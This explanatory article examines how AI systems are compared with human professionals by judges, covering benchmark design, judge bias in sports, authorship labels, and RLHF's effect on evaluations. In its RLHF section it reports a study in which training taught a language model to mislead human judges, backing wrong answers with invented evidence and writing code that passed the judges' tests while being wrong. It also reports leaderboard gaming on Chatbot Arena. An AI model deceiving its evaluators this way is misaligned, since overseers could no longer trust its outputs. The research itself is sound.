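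On the usual Elo scale, Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over the DeepSeek model means it would win about 82% of their comparisons, as judged by AI. This doesn't show how often it would beat a professional. Because no professional has a rating, the ratings would be the same whether all the systems were above human level or below it.

The two tests are easy to confuse because they use the same tasks and company announcements have moved from one to the other. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) lists GDPval-AA ratings, including 1,747.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no win rate against professionals. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* list neither. The systems have improved since April 2026, but OpenAI's later announcements don't show how far the systems now lead professionals.

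OpenAI did not regard AI judges as a full replacement for humans on GDPval. Its automated judge for the original test agreed with human judges 66% of the time, while human judges agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues called the automated judge experimental and continued to recommend human experts. Artificial Analysis uses newer models as judges, which may be considerably better, but even if they agreed with humans, its leaderboard would still have no human contestant to compare the models with.

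### Medical consultations by text

In medicine, judges have compared whole conversations rather than finished documents. Google built AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, to interview patients and suggest diagnoses. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) compared it with 20 primary care doctors across 159 invented cases. Trained actors played the patients and consulted both AMIE and a doctor by text chat, in random order and without being told which was which.

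The actors rated their experience of the consultation, including whether the other party was polite and seemed to care. Specialist doctors rated the quality of the questions, the diagnosis and the proposed treatment. AMIE did better than the primary care doctors on 30 of the specialists' 32 criteria and on 25 of the actors' 26. The researchers had designed each case around a known condition, so they could also check the diagnoses against it, and AMIE's were more accurate than the doctors'.

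That last result makes the study stronger than one based on preferences alone. But the long list of criteria is less impressive than it looks, because one good overall impression can raise the marks for listening, explaining and planning together (the halo effect).

The doctors were also working in an unfamiliar format, since they normally see and hear their patients and few of them conduct consultations entirely by typing. The format suited a system trained on text, and Tu and colleagues acknowledged the problem. The data support the claim that AMIE conducted better text consultations with actors than these 20 doctors did. The result could differ in an ordinary clinic, where doctors can examine patients and, unlike with actors, the patients' health can improve or worsen afterwards.

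Later versions of AMIE were tested on more of a doctor's work. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab et al., 2025), patient actors could send images such as heart traces or photographs of a rash. Across 105 cases, specialists rated AMIE above primary care doctors on 7 of 9 criteria about the images and on 29 of 32 others. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu et al., 2025) compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on treatment over several visits, using 100 cases. Specialists' ratings of AMIE's overall reasoning about treatment were "non-inferior" to the doctors', meaning not lower by more than a margin the researchers had set. The specialists also rated AMIE's plans as more precise and closer to clinical guidelines.

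The second result shows that AMIE's advantage extended beyond making a diagnosis at the end of a single chat. It doesn't necessarily mean that AMIE manages illness better than doctors do, because a plan can match the guidelines closely and still be wrong for a patient who can't afford the drug or won't take it.

### Fiction in another author's style

In one experiment, whether judges preferred AI fiction to professional fiction depended on how the researchers had prepared the AI system. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with graduate training in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, and had AI systems do the same. Then 159 readers, some with the same graduate training as the writers and others from the general public, compared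 the passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

In the first part, the researchers gave ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini written instructions and examples. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writers' passages, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality, where 1 means no preference and lower values favour the human. The general public had mixed views. In the second part, the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of each author it was to imitate. Expert readers preferred these AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style.

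The advantage was much larger in style than in quality, unsurprisingly, since the task was imitation and the system had been trained on everything the author had written. The extra training also removed many of the features that make AI prose recognisable. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the passages from the ordinary systems but only 3% of those from the specially trained ones.

The professionals in this study were also imitating award-winning authors. Nobody compared the system's passages with new work by those authors, so the data don't show that AI writes better fiction than they do. The study also didn't cover plots, characters or anything else that needs more than 450 words. But expert readers did prefer a specially trained system's short imitations to those by highly trained human writers. The ordinary systems' earlier loss doesn't prove a lasting human advantage, because one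 change in training was enough to reverse it.

### Replies to people in distress

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) studied emotional support in *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate than Expert Humans*. In four experiments with 556 participants, people read short descriptions of someone's good or bad personal experience, followed by written replies from an AI system and from humans. Members of the public wrote some of the human replies, which the researchers had selected. In one comparison, trained crisis responders wrote the human replies.

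Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate and preferred them overall, including when the alternative came from a crisis responder. They still did so when the researchers revealed which replies came from AI, which is evidence against the common explanation that people favour AI only because they mistake it for a human. Participants also felt the AI replies conveyed more understanding and care, which partly explained the higher compassion ratings.

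The judges were third parties, not the people who had described the experiences, and none of them was in a crisis at the time. The person who receives a reply may find it hollow even if an onlooker finds it compassionate.

Writing a single reply is also a small part of a crisis responder's job. Responders have to find out whether a caller is in immediate danger, keep the conversation going and sometimes persuade the caller to accept help. The study supports the claim that outside readers found the AI's individual replies more compassionate than those of trained responders. To find out whether AI gives better support, researchers would have to compare how distressed people fared after getting help from AI or from trained responders.

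### Machine translation, judged again

Machine translation has the longest record of such claims, and researchers have retested several of them. Microsoft claimed in 2018 that its Chinese-to-English system matched human translators, but when Läubli and colleagues showed professional translators whole articles instead of single sentences, the translators preferred the human translations.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) described a different problem with the test. Translators had produced much of the "Chinese" text from English originals for the test, so the system was translating it back. Translated text tends to be simpler and more conventional than text written by a native speaker, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. When the researchers considered only articles originally written in Chinese, they found evidence that the system had not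 reached parity.

They also found important errors in the human translations used as the baseline, which would have made parity easier to reach. Professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human work from machine work. The original data showed only that bilingual judges, scoring single sentences from a partly translated test set, found no significant difference between the system and one set of human translations, which is a much smaller claim than the one Microsoft announced.

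WMT is an annual conference at which research groups and companies submit translation systems for comparison. The official 2019 results suggested that machines had reached parity with human translators in some language pairs and had been "super-human" from English to German. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation at WMT 2019* (2020), Toral repeated the judging with more proficient judges, who saw more context and had no reference translation to compare the others with. He found that the English-to-German system was on par with the human translator but not better, and he rejected the claims of parity in the other language pairs.

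That exception shows that stricter judging doesn't automatically favour humans. If professional translators simply disliked machine output, or if whole documents always exposed it, no system would have passed.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of expertise on a larger scale in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They had professional translators read full documents translated by leading English-to-German and Chinese-to-English systems from WMT 2020 and mark every error they found. Serious errors, such as those that changed the meaning, normally counted for five points and minor ones for one. The resulting ranking was very different from the one based on crowd workers' overall scores for each translation. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones.

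Some programs that score translations automatically produced rankings closer to the professionals' than the crowd workers did. Human judges evidently don't always do better than programs when they lack the skill or time to find the errors. But the study changed both the judges and their method, so its results don't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of having to mark each error.

WMT has since applied many of these lessons. For the 2025 round, the organisers had professional annotators mark errors in the translations, gave systems whole documents to translate, and deliberately chose harder material (Kocmi et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). They ranked the systems separately for each language pair, because a system that beats a professional translating from English into German may still lose to one in a language for which it had far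 less training text.

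## Do judges favour one side?

In many of these comparisons, the judges had the same job as the people whose work they judged. A translator who prefers the human version may have found mistakes in the machine's, or may want translators to win. A judge is biased, perhaps without knowing it, if her marks depend systematically on who performed and not only on how well they did.

A judge's marks can also differ from the rest of the panel's for reasons other than bias. She might miss a bent knee, but that mistake could help any gymnast, and such errors, known as noise, tend to cancel out over many routines. A lenient judge gives everyone high marks, which favours nobody as long as she marks all the contestants. Bias consistently helps the same side, so collecting more marks from biased judges gives a more precise result that is still wrong.

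### How to measure a judge's bias

Suppose an Italian judge gives an Italian gymnast 8.5 for execution, while the other judges give an average of 8.2. They all watched the same routine, so the gymnast can't have earned the extra 0.3 by having a good day. But the judge may be lenient. If she usually marks foreign gymnasts 0.2 higher than her colleagues do, only 0.1 of the gap is left to explain. Researchers average such gaps over many routines, so that noise cancels out, and calculate

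bias = average gap for compatriots − average gap for everyone else

where each gap is the judge's mark minus the other judges' average for the same performance.

A judge who scores everyone generously can seem to favour compatriots if researchers don't correct for leniency. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviewed 68 publications, 34 of which tested whether judges favoured compatriots. Half of these ignored leniency. The 12 that controlled for it with regression models, which can separate several influences at once, consistently found favouritism in sports including skating, ski jumping, diving and dressage.

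Braeunig put the bias at 13% to 50% of the within-performance standard deviation, which measures how much judges' marks for the same performance vary. Figure skating is near the top of that range. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) reports that skating judges ranked compatriots 0.45 standard deviations higher than other judges did. A researcher can detect a bias that large from only 20 to 25 performances.

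The bias is smaller in freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks on the walls of a snow channel and each judge gives a single mark out of 100. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied seasons when every judge's mark counted. Judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than their colleagues gave for the same run. The bias was about 16% of the standard deviation of judges' marks for the same run for men and 17% for women, but 29% in men's finals. On panels of five, judges gave compatriots the highest mark 28% of the time, compared with the 20% expected without bias.

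Heiniger and Mercier, who analysed judges' accuracy in *Judging the Judges*, also studied favouritism in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (2018). They measured it relative to an average judge's typical error, which shrinks as routines get better. In men's artistic gymnastics, the standard deviation of that error is 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0 and only 0.09 for one worth 9.5. The table gives the bias as a multiple of this standard deviation.

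| Discipline | All gymnasts | Top eight in finals |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trampoline | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

Heiniger and Mercier wrote that judges "bend the rules further when it counts", but part of the increase arises because they measured bias relative to the judges' usual error for a routine of that quality. Judges make smaller errors on better routines, so a bias of 0.43 on a men's routine worth 8.0 and a bias of 0.68 on a finalist's routine worth 9.0 both amount to about 0.10 points. Braeunig found mixed evidence on whether higher stakes increase favouritism in other sports.

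Judges varied widely around these averages. Some gymnastics judges had a bias two or three times the typical error, while Dutch judges in the men's events were slightly harsher on compatriots than on others. Judges showed little sign of marking down their compatriots' closest rivals.

A judge can favour compatriots without intending to. Judges and athletes who train in the same national system learn to value the same style, so a judge may sincerely think that a compatriot's routine was better. A lawyer could likewise favour a memo that follows the conventions of her profession over one that doesn't.

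### Vote trading and the 2002 scandal

Comparing judges on the same panel understates favouritism if the other judges are also helping the athlete. Zitzewitz therefore also compared the marks that skaters received with and without a compatriot on the panel. When a compatriot was present, the other judges also raised their marks, each by about a third as much as the compatriot did.

Small favours from many judges add up. Suppose the compatriot adds 0.3 points and eight colleagues add 0.1 each. Together they add 1.1 points, of which 0.8, or 73%, comes from the colleagues. Zitzewitz estimated the colleagues' share at 70% to 75%. A comparison within the panel would reveal only that the compatriot was 0.2 points more generous than the others.

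Zitzewitz thought the colleagues might be trading votes, each helping another's skaters in return for help with their own. Skating had already had scandals of this kind. In 1998, a judge secretly recorded a Ukrainian colleague, Yuri Balkov, saying in advance how he planned to rank the skaters. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a Russian pair won gold although most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said her national federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing. She later withdrew the statement. A deal needed only five of the nine judges, because under the rules of the time a pair that five judges ranked first would win even if the other four ranked it last.

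In ski jumping, a judge gives a compatriot a higher mark, but the other four judges each mark the jumper slightly lower, which cancels the advantage (Zitzewitz, 2014, *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*). Judges in skating do not offset each other's bias in this way, and Zitzewitz links the difference to who appoints them. Ski jumping's international federation chose the least biased judges for events such as the Olympics, while skating's national federations chose the most biased.

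Braeunig is more cautious about both patterns. Dressage judges also give higher marks to riders who have a compatriot on the panel, possibly because they don't want to disagree with a colleague. In ski jumping, the evidence that judges compensate for one another weakens once researchers allow for athletes performing better at home. Braeunig also argues that vote trading adds little in skating, because the total effect of having a compatriot on the panel was only 14% to 18% of the within-performance standard deviation, near the low end of the estimates for national bias alone.

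That last argument compares two different things, the rise in the whole panel's average (14% to 18%) and one judge's departure from the others (0.45). On a panel of nine, a judge who is 0.45 standard deviations too generous raises the average by only 0.05, or 5%, so the other judges must have contributed most of the rest. The marks can't show whether they did so because of a deal, although Zitzewitz found that skaters benefited slightly from having compatriots on the panels of other events at the same competition, which is how the alleged 2002 deal worked.

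### Hiding who gave which mark

After the scandal, the International Skating Union stopped disclosing which judge had given which mark. It argued that a judge could then break a corrupt deal without being found out. Opponents replied that outsiders could no longer catch biased judges.

Researchers could no longer compare individual judges, but Zitzewitz could still test whether a skater's average mark was higher with a compatriot on the panel. This advantage, which combines the effects of favouritism and any vote trading, rose by about 20% after the change, though the increase was not statistically significant. But the advantage showed no sign of the intended fall, even though the average panel had grown from 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted each judge's influence.

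Zitzewitz found that, under the later points system, having a compatriot on the panel raised only the marks that depended on judges' opinions. It made no difference to the formula-based value of a skater's jumps and spins or to deductions for falls, which leave judges little discretion. This suggests that the higher marks didn't come from skaters performing better when a compatriot was judging. Zitzewitz also controlled for home events, since skaters and compatriot judges are both more likely to be at events near home.

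In his 2014 article, Zitzewitz cited the 20% rise as a sign that transparency is the better approach, without mentioning that the rise was not statistically significant. His data support the weaker conclusion that anonymity did not noticeably reduce bias. Braeunig's review contains mixed results on transparency. Publishing judges' marks seemed to reduce favouritism in ski jumping, but a 2024 study of skating found no such benefit.

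### Famous skaters

Reputation bias is the tendency to give a well-known contestant the benefit of the doubt. A skating judge who expects a world champion to land a jump cleanly may overlook a shaky landing that she would notice in a newcomer.

Bias towards well-known competitors is harder to measure than national bias. If one of nine judges is French, researchers can compare that judge's marks for a French skater with the other eight judges' marks. But all nine judges know who the world champion is, so none of them can serve as a comparison. The champion's higher marks could also be deserved.

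The closest evidence in Braeunig's review is about familiarity in gymnastics. In experiments by Ste-Marie, judges gave higher marks to gymnasts they had seen before. In related experiments, memories of an earlier performance affected judges even when the athlete wore different clothes the second time. Braeunig expects the effect to be limited in real competitions, because judges who remember an athlete can try to correct for the bias. If skating judges respond the same way, a skater whose programme they have watched all season has a small advantage over one they have never seen.

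### The same work with a different label

Tests of AI have a similar problem, because every human judge is on the same side as the human contestants, so there is no neutral judge for comparison. Researchers can still test for favouritism by keeping the work the same and changing what judges believe about its author.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They paired 30 of Queneau's versions, in English translation, with versions by GPT-4 and asked 556 people which of the two better matched the intended style. Some people saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names and some saw them swapped. Thirteen AI models also did the test.

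| Labels | People chose GPT-4's version | AI judges chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People's preference for GPT-4's versions was 13.7 percentage points higher when the labels were swapped than when they were correct, even though the texts were the same. GPT-4 appeared no better than Queneau at matching a style when the labels were correct, but it had a small, significant lead when there were no labels. A biased test can therefore understate what a system can do.

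The labels named Queneau, so some people may have been responding to his fame rather than to the author being human. Haverals and Martin got similar results with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but tried them only on AI judges. Those judges were far more biased than people, with a swing of 34.3 points, so replacing human judges with AI would not have made the test fairer.

Labels may matter less to human judges when they can check the work against a clear rule. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. People chose that attempt 39% of the time when they knew it was GPT-4's and 18% of the time when they thought a human had written it. Only about 30 people saw each version of the labels, so the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the human label helped. AI judges chose the same attempt 29% of the time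 when it was correctly labelled and 64% of the time when it was labelled as human.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) compares the effect of a label with that of the work itself by varying both the true author and the stated author of advice for a friend whose relationship was in trouble. In an experiment with 500 participants, GPT-4's advice scored an average of 4.05 out of 5 and human advice 3.46. Advice labelled as human scored 3.91, and advice labelled as AI scored 3.60. The true author had about twice as large an effect as the label (0.53 against 0.26 standard deviations). An earlier experiment with 641 participants, in which the labels were less prominent, found no significant effect of the label on quality ratings.

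GPT-4's lead was large enough to hold despite an unfavourable label. However, the human advice came from ordinary participants rather than counsellors, and the researchers had chosen the texts that earlier readers thought sounded most human. The lead could have been smaller against stronger human work, and the label could then have decided the result.

Other experiments have also given mixed results. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* reports that students rated exam questions as slightly less relevant and slightly less well worded when the label said ChatGPT had written them. Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a story of about 200 words and found that the AI or human label did not reliably change their average ratings. People with a more positive attitude to AI were more likely to recommend stories labelled as AI-written, but not stories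 labelled as human-written. Recruiting AI enthusiasts as judges could therefore bias the result in the system's favour.

Earlier research mostly found that people rate work lower when they believe AI made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same paintings less when they thought a machine had made them, and *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes others in which people preferred AI answers until they learned the source. But in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments on compassionate replies, people still preferred the AI's replies after learning who had written them. The size of the penalty evidently depends on the work and the judges.

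Whether judges favour one side may also depend on what else they expect to see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Telling people that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in its host only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of AI and human profiles. Judges who compare AI work with human work always know they are looking at a mixture.

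### Can judges guess the source anyway?

Blinding is the usual defence against this bias. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared AI prose with the work of expert writers without telling its judges which was which, though blinded judges can still guess.

Many professionals are poor at telling AI text from human text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews several tests, including one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not reliably tell AI advice from an expert's. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, a study of medical school essays, assessors correctly identified the source 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

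Even when judges identify AI writing with an average accuracy near 50%, a few of them can be nearly always right. One of the medical school assessors classified every answer correctly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used AI for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Blinding may therefore become less effective as more professionals use AI at work, unless AI writing becomes harder to recognise.

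Blinding failed in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, where three evaluators compared answers by ChatGPT and by doctors to questions about medicines. The evaluators were not shown who wrote each answer, but they could reliably tell which were ChatGPT's. They rated the doctors' answers higher. Those answers may well have been better, but readers can't tell from the scores how much was due to quality and how much to a preference for doctors. The evaluators had also co-written the study.

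Judges' beliefs about who wrote an answer can influence their scores, even when those beliefs are often wrong. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians identified the source of psychological advice at about chance level, yet gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. That belief may have raised their ratings, or they may have concluded that an expert wrote the advice because it impressed them.

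There is evidence that people take quality as a sign of human authorship. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. In *Beauty Is Human*, people who loved an AI image likewise tended to think a human had made it. A link between judges' ratings and their guesses about who made the work is therefore weak evidence of bias unless researchers also control what judges believe about its origin.

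Haverals and Martin's figures give a rough idea of how much guessing could matter. Assume that a judge who guesses the authors behaves as if the texts carried those labels. If judges guess correctly in a share a of the pairs and wrongly in the rest, then

GPT-4's win rate = 47.8% × a + 61.5% × (1 − a)

If half the guesses are right, the system's result is 54.7%, close to the 55.3% that Haverals and Martin found without labels. Random guesses change the result little on average, since they help each side about equally often. If 90% of guesses are right, the result falls to 49.2%. If only 30% are right, because judges keep mistaking the better text for human work, it rises to 57.4%.

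### When a small bias decides the result

Judges' bias is often small compared with differences in skill. Under skating's old scoring system, marks varied about three times as much between skaters in the same round as between judges of the same performance. A bias of 0.45 within-performance standard deviations is therefore only about 0.15 of the standard deviation between skaters. It also affects only one judge's marks, so it can't make a poor skater the champion.

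However, a medal depends on the gap between neighbours in the ranking, which may be tiny. Heiniger and Mercier recalculated the results of artistic gymnastics finals without the marks that judges had given to compatriots. In all-around finals, where gymnasts compete on every apparatus and officials struggle to keep judges from marking compatriots, the order changed 42% of the time, including one change to the medal positions. Some of those changes would have happened even without favouritism, since removing any judge's mark can reorder gymnasts who are almost level. In finals on a single apparatus, the FIG chose judges from other countries, so only 4 of 740 performances had a mark from a compatriot.

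The same applies to win rates. Suppose a system wins 53% of 2,000 independent comparisons with no ties. The margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the lead is statistically significant. But if judges' bias added four points to the system's win rate, an unbiased panel would have given it only 49%, and if bias took four points away, 57%. The margin of error doesn't account for bias because it measures only random variation.

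A larger lead is less likely to be due entirely to judges' bias. On GDPval, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 61.0% against professionals, with no ties allowed, which is 11 points above an even split. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, labels moved people's choices by six to eight points in either direction from the result without labels. If GPT-5.2 Thinking benefited from a bias of that size, its real lead was only a few points. If the judges instead favoured members of their own profession, its real lead was larger than OpenAI reported.

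## Can a contestant win by pleasing judges rather than performing better?

An impartial judge can still reward the wrong things. Suppose a surveyor has an hour to compare two reports on a damp wall. She can't visit the house, so she can't tell which report is right about the cause, but she can see that one is longer, has labelled photographs and states the cause without hedging. When human surveyors write the reports, these features are a reasonable guide to accuracy, because someone who has spent a day at the house has more to describe and more reason to be confident.

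The guide becomes less reliable once contestants depend on her approval. Adding headings and deleting "possibly" is much quicker than finding a leak, and it wins slightly more comparisons. If only winners get more work, or if a developer adjusts a computer program towards whatever won, these features spread to reports that never found the leak, and scores go up while the walls stay damp. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive the judge. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

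### Harder routines, higher execution marks

Execution judges in gymnastics are supposed to ignore how difficult a routine is. Morgan and Rotthoff (2014), in *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score*, found that gymnasts who attempted harder routines still received higher execution marks. They called this difficulty bias. Diving's world body warns judges about the same bias, according to *Maximizing Diver Score by Examining Discrepancies in Diver Competency and Judges’ Marks* (2023).

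The obvious objection is that better gymnasts can do harder routines and also do them more cleanly. Rotthoff (2020), in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, addressed this with 1,239 performances from the 2013 world championships. He compared each gymnast's marks across different apparatus, so that being a better gymnast overall could not explain the result. Men showed no difficulty bias, but women did. For a routine whose difficulty was d standard deviations above the average, his estimates for women imply that the execution mark changed by

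0.195d − 0.147d²

standard deviations. Moving from one standard deviation below average difficulty to the average raised the execution mark by 0.34 standard deviations. Moving from the average to one standard deviation above it added only 0.05. Most of the apparent bonus for hard routines was therefore a penalty for easy ones.

That pattern could appear even if the judges are perfectly fair. The difficulty panel gives credit for what a gymnast actually performs, so a gymnast who falls in the middle of an element can lose difficulty as well as execution points. The routine is then scored as easy and also gets a low execution mark. Some routines in the data must have gone very badly, since the lowest execution mark was more than nine standard deviations below the average. A gymnast may also be unusually good on one apparatus and choose a harder routine there. Rotthoff acknowledges that the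 ideal test would assign difficulty at random, which a real competition can't do.

*Cultural Bias* (Callahan, Mulholland and Rotthoff, 2016) provides some evidence that judges contribute to the link between difficulty and execution marks. At the 2009 world championships, extra difficulty raised execution marks more when the gymnast's country and the judge's country had a trade agreement, which the researchers treated as a sign of shared culture. Falls alone would not explain this difference, since the deduction for a fall is the same whatever the judge's nationality.

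Rotthoff reports an argument that at least one country deliberately chooses very hard routines at the expense of execution. A harder routine also earns a higher difficulty score, so the strategy could make sense with unbiased judges and doesn't prove that the country's coaches are exploiting a bias.

### Training a system on people's approval

Gymnasts and coaches have to work out what judges like, whereas AI developers often build judges' approval directly into training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people rate a system's answers or choose the better of two. Asking people about every answer would be too expensive, so developers then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict people's judgments. Finally, the main system produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely.

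The developer wants good answers, but the training rewards answers that a reward model predicts people will approve of. If people tend to approve of confident answers, the reward model will learn to score those answers highly, and the main system will learn to sound confident.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an early study, found that people respond to confidence. One group of crowd workers marked errors in AI answers, and another rated the answers' overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The researchers then gave systems hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or uncertain, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors in answers that sounded authoritative. They also thought the uncertain answers contained more factual errors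 than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when such judgements become the training target. Their system read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Human judges, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In one version, the system was trained with a reward model that had learned from the public's votes on a chatbot website. This training raised the judges' approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved the system's accuracy. On questions that the system got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. The system had learned to support its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

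A second task, writing programs, shows more directly how a system can adapt to judges' habits. In a pilot study, students who checked programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers therefore rewarded the system for passing the two simplest tests. Judges approved the trained system's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, again with almost no gain in correctness. Some of the programs were partly wrong but passed every test the judges thought of.

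These models were small by today's standards, and the judges had only minutes, so the figures don't measure how often a current system would mislead a professional with several hours to judge. But the researchers used a standard training method and never told the system to mislead anyone.

Other research has found similar preferences for length and formatting. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that preference models, including those that learn from human choices, favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that biasing less than 1% of the training data is enough to create a significant bias. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that AI judges also put style ahead of factual accuracy, and that their preferences did not correlate with separate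 measures of knowledge or safety.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, is the best-known public ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed systems and votes for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into Elo-style ratings. A high rating is valuable publicity, so developers have a strong reason to learn what voters like.

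In April 2025, Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 "customized" to "optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the customized version's comparisons, added the publicly released version to the site and updated its rules.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 models on the site before releasing Llama 4. A developer could test many versions and publish only the best score. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, enough to raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 57%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on the site.

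Arena replied that this number depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would differ. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to a 51.6% win rate, and said even this would disappear as new votes came in. Willison objected that an earlier response from Arena had not addressed the main complaint, that developers could hide their weaker scores.

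The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a version can come first for different reasons. Suppose that differences between versions' scores come from quality, superficial appeal and luck in the voting, and that these are independent and follow bell curves. On average, each factor's share of the winner's lead over a typical version then equals its share of the variance. If quality and appeal contribute 40% each and luck 20%, a version that scored 50 points above average would get 20 of those points from quality, 20 from appeal and 10 from luck. New votes would remove the 10 points from luck, but the 20 from appeal would remain, because new voters like the same things.

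Arena argued that any substantial gain must come from "substantial model improvements". That is true if an improvement means anything voters prefer, but it doesn't follow that the system has become more accurate or useful.

Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer could gain by training on data from Chatbot Arena. They trained three versions of a small model on the same amount of data, but with a different share from the site in each. The win rates below are against a Meta model on difficult requests from the site, with an AI model as the judge. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that needs no judge.

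| Share of training data from the site | Win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled without any gain in knowledge. Arena pointed out that this test had no human voters, so the result can't show how much the model's rating on the real site would have risen. The model may also have improved in ways that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure, such as following instructions.

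### Adjusting a ranking for length

Organisers can use statistics to estimate how much of a system's success comes from style. In a made-up example, judges compare two systems on 1,000 requests, and the first usually writes longer answers.

| Length of the answers | Comparisons | Wins for the first system |
|---|---|---|
| First system's answer much longer | 800 | 448 (56%) |
| About equal | 200 | 90 (45%) |
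| All | 1,000 | 538 (53.8%) |

The first system wins overall, but it loses when the answers are about the same length. The adjustment treats length almost as if it were an extra contestant with a strength of its own:

log-odds that the first system wins = difference in strength + effect of length

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. At equal length, the second system's log-odds are ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20, which is the difference in strength between the two systems. When its answer is much longer, they rise to ln(0.56/0.44), or +0.24, so the extra length is worth 0.44. On an Elo-style scale, the first system goes from about 35 points ahead to about 42 points behind.

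A real leaderboard estimates the effect of length from all its comparisons, so it doesn't need many equal-length answers for every pair of systems. When LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) first applied the method to Chatbot Arena, length had a far larger effect than headings, bold text or lists. Adjusting for length alone moved the small model GPT-4o mini from 6th to 8th, and adjusting for formatting as well moved it to 11th.

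Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard. The left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other answer, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Adjusting for length changed which systems ranked first (ties are possible).

| System | Rank before adjustment | Rank after adjusting for length |
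|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 |

Users of Scale AI's site also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. The company suggested that users might associate a wait with careful thought.

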